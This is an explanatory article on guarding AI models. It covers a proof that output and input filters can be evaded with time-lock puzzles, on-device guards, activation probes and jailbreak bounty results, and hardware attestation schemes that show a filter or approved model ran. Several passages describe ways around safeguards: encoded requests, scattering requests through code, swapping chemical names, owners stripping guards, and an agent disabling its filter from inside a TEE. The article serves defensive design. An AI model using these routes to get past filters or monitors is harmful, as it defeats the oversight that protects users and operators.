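The proof assumes a measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can access. This measure represents what eventually happens when someone uses the model's answer. The altered model hides a time-lock puzzle in a harmless-looking answer, and the harm depends on the puzzle's solution. Solving the puzzle takes 2^*λ* squarings, far more than the model could do. A filter that runs for up to 2^(*ελ*) steps has almost no chance of telling these answers from harmless ones.

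In that extreme form, no ordinary user could solve the puzzle either. Ball and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose an easier puzzle, which a faster filter would let through and a patient user could then solve.

The theorem doesn't apply when harm is easy to recognise, as with a slur in a custom emoji. Ball and colleagues say output filters are trivial to build in such cases. They are more concerned about answers whose effects are hard to predict, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers.

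### Which guards have the gap

A small guard on a phone has less computing power than the large cloud model it protects. LiteLMGuard, for example, has 15 million weights, so a 70-billion-weight cloud model is more than 4,600 times its size. An attacker could get past the guard by encoding a request and asking the cloud model to decode it. The guard could still reject obviously harmful requests with little computation, but the operator would need another check in the cloud.

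The time-lock theorem about prompts doesn't apply if the operator runs a guard as powerful as the model it guards, but Marinov and Fitzgerald note that an attacker might still design prompts to fool such a guard. *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, an announcement from the US standards institute NIST, describes a separate proof that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack. The announcement recommends continuous monitoring and updates, which are harder to provide on phones than on a company's own servers.

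The gap may not exist when a small guard protects an equally small local model. If the model can't decode a cipher, it can't answer a request hidden in it. But two models of the same size may do different amounts of computation. A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" may finish after a token or two, while the main model can decode a message over hundreds of tokens. The guard could write out its reasoning too, but the user would have to wait for it.

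Bonsai 27B with a 1-billion-weight guard is an intermediate case, in which the model does about 22 times as much arithmetic per token as the guard. The theorem describes what happens as *t* and *λ* grow, so a developer can't use it to judge whether a ratio of 22 is dangerous. An owner who wants unfiltered answers from a local model can turn the guard off without needing a puzzle.

### Reusing the model's own calculations

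The input-filter theorem applies to filters outside the model. An activation probe does little arithmetic itself, but it reads activations that the model has already computed. If the model decodes a disguised request, its activations may reflect the decoded meaning, and the probe can use that without decoding the request itself.

Nobody has proved that this always works, but there is good evidence from a large deployed model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

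Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a long piece of computer code, or by having the model replace the names of chemicals with harmless words. Such substitutions may be hard to recognise from the answer alone, so the researchers tried a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust than the previous pair but used 50% more compute.

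To reduce the computation, they put a linear probe in front of it. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from all the model's layers at every token. For Gemma 3 27B, the researchers estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with 4 billion weights.

The training data has one label for each whole conversation, although a harmful conversation may begin harmlessly. If *z̄ₜ* is the probe's score at token *t*, averaged over 16 tokens, training gives that token's error this weight:

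*wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)*

Tokens with high scores count most, so training doesn't push the probe to raise its score during a harmless opening, but it heavily penalises a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Averaging prevents one unusual token from triggering the filter.

In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The system then combines their scores:

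*score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score*

Combining the two works better than using either alone because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe forwarded about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

The researchers paid people to look for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. They classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

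| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system used about one-fortieth of the computing that the single exchange classifier needed. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it added roughly 1% to the computing needed to serve Claude Opus 4.

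Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in enough detail. One success is too few to estimate a precise rate. The same number of attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities at the previous system's rate, and between one and two at the two-classifier version's rate. The final system's advantage in robustness could be partly due to chance, but its reduction in compute is too large to be explained that way.

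The paid testers had also found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier version, but experts outside that programme did, using automated tools. The final system may have similar weaknesses that the testers didn't find in 1,736 hours. Still, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, reports that Google DeepMind also uses systems that begin with a probe.

### Where a probe has to run

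A probe normally has to run on the machine that holds the layer it reads, because the activations stay there and the model discards them after use. A gateway that receives only text can't run one. Sending the activations to another machine would take about 377 KB per token for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, at 16 bits per number. That machine would also have to reply before the user received the next piece of the answer.

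Reading only the layers on one machine makes a probe less accurate. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe that used every layer let through about 1.4% of successful jailbreaks, and versions with fewer layers did worse. Split inference doesn't rule out a probe that covers every layer, though, because a weighted sum is easy to divide:

*score = w₁·h₁ + w₂·h₂ + … + w_L·h_L + b*

Here *h₁* to *h_L* are the activations from the model's *L* layers. Each machine could add up the terms for its own layers and send one number per token to the machine that releases the answer. The operator would have to trust every machine to send the correct number, and a device owner who ran the first few layers could send a false one.

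If the whole model is on a phone, the probe has to run there too. A probe of the size above would fit easily, since it has about 188,000 weights and takes up less than 1 MB, compared with 440 MB for Meta's phone guard. But a small model's activations may reveal less about a request than Claude's do, and the larger classifier that checks suspicious conversations might not fit. The phone could send those conversations to the cloud, but the user would lose privacy and offline use.

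The phone's owner could remove the probe, as with other guards on the phone, unless it shared protected memory with the model. With ArrowCloak, the probe would have to run inside the TEE, because the GPU has only disguised activations.

Anthropic says that a model's internal activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final answer. But its testers could only send prompts and read the answers. A device owner who extracted both the weights and the probe could search privately for wording that kept the probe's score low.

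## Proof-of-Guardrail: showing that a filter ran

People who use an AI system on someone else's machine usually can't tell whether its safety filter is running, because an unfiltered answer can look just like a filtered one. A chatbot developer may advertise a filter and then turn it off because it slows the answers down. An operator has the same problem checking the filter on an edge node in a customer's building. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) presents a protocol that lets a developer prove that a particular filter ran before a particular answer went out.

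The developer could show that the filter ran by letting everyone inspect the whole system, but an agent's instructions are often a trade secret. Jin and colleagues therefore make the filter public and keep the agent private.

### From public code to a signed answer

The developer puts the filter and its settings in a wrapper program and publishes the source code. When the developer loads this program into a TEE, the TEE computes its hash, *m*. The developer loads the private agent only after this step, so the hash doesn't depend on the agent and reveals nothing about its instructions. From then on, the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper.

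When a user sends a prompt, *x*, the agent writes a response, *r*, under the filter's control. The wrapper then calculates:

*d = Hash(x, r)*

The TEE signs *m* and *d* together, using a key that the developer can't access, and the user receives the signed document along with the answer.

The user's software checks that the signature leads back to the TEE's provider. It compares *m* with the hash of the published wrapper, which anyone can calculate from the source code. It also hashes the prompt and the answer and compares the result with *d*. *m* does not match if the developer has removed the filter, and *d* does not match if the developer has edited the answer after the filter approved it or attached an old proof to a new answer.

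Jin and colleagues built a Telegram bot this way with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and GPT-5.1 as the language model. The only model service OpenClaw can contact is a small server inside the TEE. The server forwards requests to GPT-5.1 and applies the filter to both requests and responses. The researchers turned off streaming to make filtering easier.

The bot's proofs leave the prompt out of *d*, and the developer relays the messages. A dishonest developer could therefore take "Yes, that's safe" from one conversation and present it, with a valid proof, as the answer to a different question. The bot also prints "tee_verified: true" under its answer, but a bot without a TEE could print the same words, so users have to request the full document and check it with software they trust.

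### Tests, delay and cost

To test the check, the researchers changed a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. The check detected the change every time. These trials show that the hashes and signatures work, but they did not test for bugs in the wrapper.

The researchers used two filters. Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion weights, looked for unsafe content, and a tool called Loki searched the web to check facts.

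| Step | Ordinary server | With the TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer, same prompts | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer, same prompts | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The extra time comes from encryption and from sending network traffic through proxies. Times varied widely between requests, so the percentages are rough. Producing the proof took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took 5.

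The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the price of a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. Over a 30-day month, that is about $138 instead of $7.50. The TEE needs a larger machine because it has to keep a Linux kernel and all the filter's software in memory. Jin and colleagues rented the TEE from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. AWS's documentation, *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, says there is no extra charge for the TEE itself, so a developer who already rents a large enough server might pay nothing more.

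### Proof of execution and proof of safety

A filter can run exactly as published and still be wrong. On a public set of chatbot conversations, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.56 for unsafe content. It missed 46% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Each unsafe answer it missed could have gone out with a valid proof. Loki missed 19% of the false answers and rejected 39% of the true ones. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

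The developer may also be the attacker. Since the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can test the agent against a private copy until its answers pass. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users with false advice while proving that every word went through the filter. The developer could also generate several answers to the same question and send the worst one that passed. Nor does a valid proof help when a request is disguised well enough to get past a weak filter.

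The wrapper can have bugs too. OpenClaw agents can execute commands, so a malicious agent might disable the filter from inside the TEE without changing *m*, which the TEE calculated before the agent was loaded. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers load only text instructions, not code.

In the tests, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the TEE, on OpenRouter, a commercial service. The public code specifies which service the wrapper contacts, and the wrapper can verify that service's identity. But the proof doesn't cover the weights that OpenRouter used, so the user has to trust OpenRouter to run the right model.

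Even with the guard inside the TEE, someone has to judge whether the public code is good. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, note that attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. Jin and colleagues expect researchers to agree on recommended filters, because most users won't study the code themselves. AI coding agents might help with the review. Xie and colleagues planted ten violations of their own system's security rules in its code and asked two agents to audit it. One found eight and the other found all ten.

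### What a phone or local server would need

AWS controls the hardware in the Proof-of-Guardrail test, and the user trusts AWS to measure the code correctly. The developer rents the server and has no physical access to it. On an edge node, the person who might want to remove the filter often does have physical access. An edge version would also need a different TEE, because AWS doesn't offer this one on Outposts, its servers for customers' own buildings, or in its Local Zones and Wavelength Zones, which are closer to users than its main data centres.

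A local server could use Intel's TDX and a confidential NVIDIA GPU. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, used this hardware to build a test environment for regulators, who could check an AI agent's behaviour without seeing its weights. Their system records each action the agent attempts and whether a guard allowed it. It combines the hashes of these records into one value, as a measured boot does with programs, so deleting, editing or reordering a record changes the result. The hardware signs this value, so one signature covers the whole run. The evidence also includes hashes of the weights of the agent's models and the guard model, which judges compliance with privacy law. The user therefore wouldn't have to trust an outside company to run the right guard.

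Signing with the hardware took about 4 milliseconds. All the checks and records added less than 1% to the running time, not counting the overhead of the TEE itself. The guard model blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the agents tested but only 81.8% of those by a third. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks, so a server owner who had stolen an attestation key could forge this evidence.

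On an Android phone, the filter could run in a virtual machine that the pKVM hypervisor protects. Android's *VM Remote Attestation* describes how such a machine proves what it is running. A remote party sends a random challenge, and the virtual machine obtains a certificate that contains the challenge and the hashes of its software. It also gets a private key that nothing else on the phone has. The wrapper could use this key to sign the hash of each prompt and answer, so the phone wouldn't need a new certificate every time. In the KNOX tests, signing with this kind of key took about 0.1 milliseconds.

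The phone would have to hash the filter's weights along with the rest of the software, or the owner could replace them with weights that label everything safe. The weights would also have to fit in the virtual machine's memory alongside its operating system, so Meta's 440 MB phone guard is a more realistic choice than a guard with 8 billion weights.

App developers would need the phone manufacturer's help to set this up because, according to Android's *Security* page, only apps signed with the phone's platform key can request permission to create protected virtual machines. An owner can also unlock the phone and replace pKVM, but unlocking changes the phone's attestation, so a remote party can detect it and reject the phone's proofs.

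Arm's CCA would offer stronger isolation. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent and its language model in separate protected virtual machines on a small board with a prototype of CCA. As in GUARANTEE, the owners sent their weights and private instructions only after attestation. The separation made answers at most 5.14% slower than when both ran as ordinary programs. But the board itself was slow, and a typical chatbot question to a 1-billion-weight model took almost five minutes. Abdollahi and colleagues expect phones to be much faster. However, CCA chips still weren't on sale, and AgenTEE doesn't protect against physical attacks.

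### AttestLLM: checking which model is running

Proof-of-Guardrail identifies the filter but not the weights of the model behind it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, present a check on the model. They want to help a phone maker whose devices come with an approved language model, which a reseller might replace with an unsafe one. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who built MobileGrail.)

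The phone maker hides a watermark of about 20 bits in each layer. For each layer, it adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity:

*L = |P(M′(A)) − B| + α‖M′ − M‖²*

*M* is the original layer and *M′* the watermarked one. *A* is a set of secret test inputs, *B* is the secret bits, and *P* is a secret table that converts the layer's output into bits. The first term makes the output encode the right bits. The second keeps the weights close to their original values, and *α* sets its strength. Watermarking changed the models' average accuracy on standard tests by at most 0.15%.

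The model runs in ordinary memory, where someone could replace it after a single start-up check. A TEE on the phone therefore repeats the check after every 100 tokens. It picks a few layers at random, copies them into protected memory, runs them on the secret inputs and reads the bits. If any bit is wrong, the model stops and the device resets.

If a model has *N* layers, an attacker has altered *t* of them, and the TEE checks *k* layers in each of *r* rounds, the attacker's chance of escaping is:

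*P(escape) = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]^r*

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a model with 36 layers, four altered and four checked each round, the attacker's chance of escaping detection is 61% in one round but 0.7% over the ten rounds of a 1,000-token conversation. Short conversations get fewer checks. An attacker who altered only one layer would escape detection in all ten rounds 31% of the time.

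On an Arm board, the checks added 8 to 9% to the time per token for models of 1 to 15 billion weights. Running the models piece by piece inside the TEE added 470 to 630%. All the watermarked models passed the checks, and no layer of an unmarked model did.

The researchers consider three kinds of attack but report measurements only for replaced weights. When they retrained four layers of an 8-billion-weight model, those four failed the check, and every layer failed when they retrained the whole model. They argue that forging the watermark would be impractical because its keys are secret. They also argue that an attacker couldn't show the TEE the approved model while running another, because the hypervisor monitors which memory the running model uses.

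That last argument relies on the phone's operating system, which Zhang and colleagues assume can be trusted. Their design therefore doesn't cover an owner with full control of Android. The watermark may also miss tiny edits, whereas any edit would change a hash. Agyemang and colleagues changed a small Apple model's answers by overwriting four weights, and a similar edit to a language model might leave all 20 watermark bits in the layer intact.

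### Refusing nodes that can't prove themselves

Together, the two methods could show a remote user that the approved model was on the device and that the approved filter checked the answer. They would have to be linked, because a device could pass the model check and then get its answer from a different model. The wrapper would need to take the answer directly from the model it had checked and sign one statement covering both. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for servers with TDX and a confidential GPU that can attest whole chat sessions in this way. The system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations.

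A proof doesn't force anyone to run the filter, but an operator can refuse to deal with machines that don't provide a proof. The most effective thing to withhold is the key to the weights, which the key server in NVIDIA's design already releases only to approved software. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a similar rule for Amazon's TEE. If the approved software includes the filter, a machine without the filter can't decrypt the model. The weights and the filter must then stay inside the TEE, or the machine's owner could get the key with the filter in place and remove the filter afterwards.

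The operator can use the same rule to retire a faulty filter. After the operator replaces the old filter's hash with the new one's, nodes with the old filter can't get the key the next time they request it. A node that has already decrypted the model could keep running, so the operator would also need to make nodes prove again, at regular intervals, which filter they are running.

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the proof arrives with the answer, after the node has received the prompt. Users can instead withhold their prompts until they have the proof. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses this order, as does a system by Xie and colleagues that relays requests to AI companies. The relay itself adds about 6 milliseconds per request. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the same order for safety audits in which several parties each have private data.

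An operator could also withhold answers that lack a valid proof. A hospital's gateway, for example, could discard such answers from a local node, which would protect staff who read answers through the gateway. But the node's owner could still run a readable copy of the model and read its answers on the node. Split inference gives the operator more control, because the cloud can refuse to run its layers until the device proves that its filter checked the prompt.

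Refusals will also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Some owners unlock their phones for harmless reasons, and some phones can't produce a remote attestation. A key server can also fail, and a device that needs a new key while offline can't run the model. The operator could let such devices use a less capable model whose weights it doesn't mind exposing.
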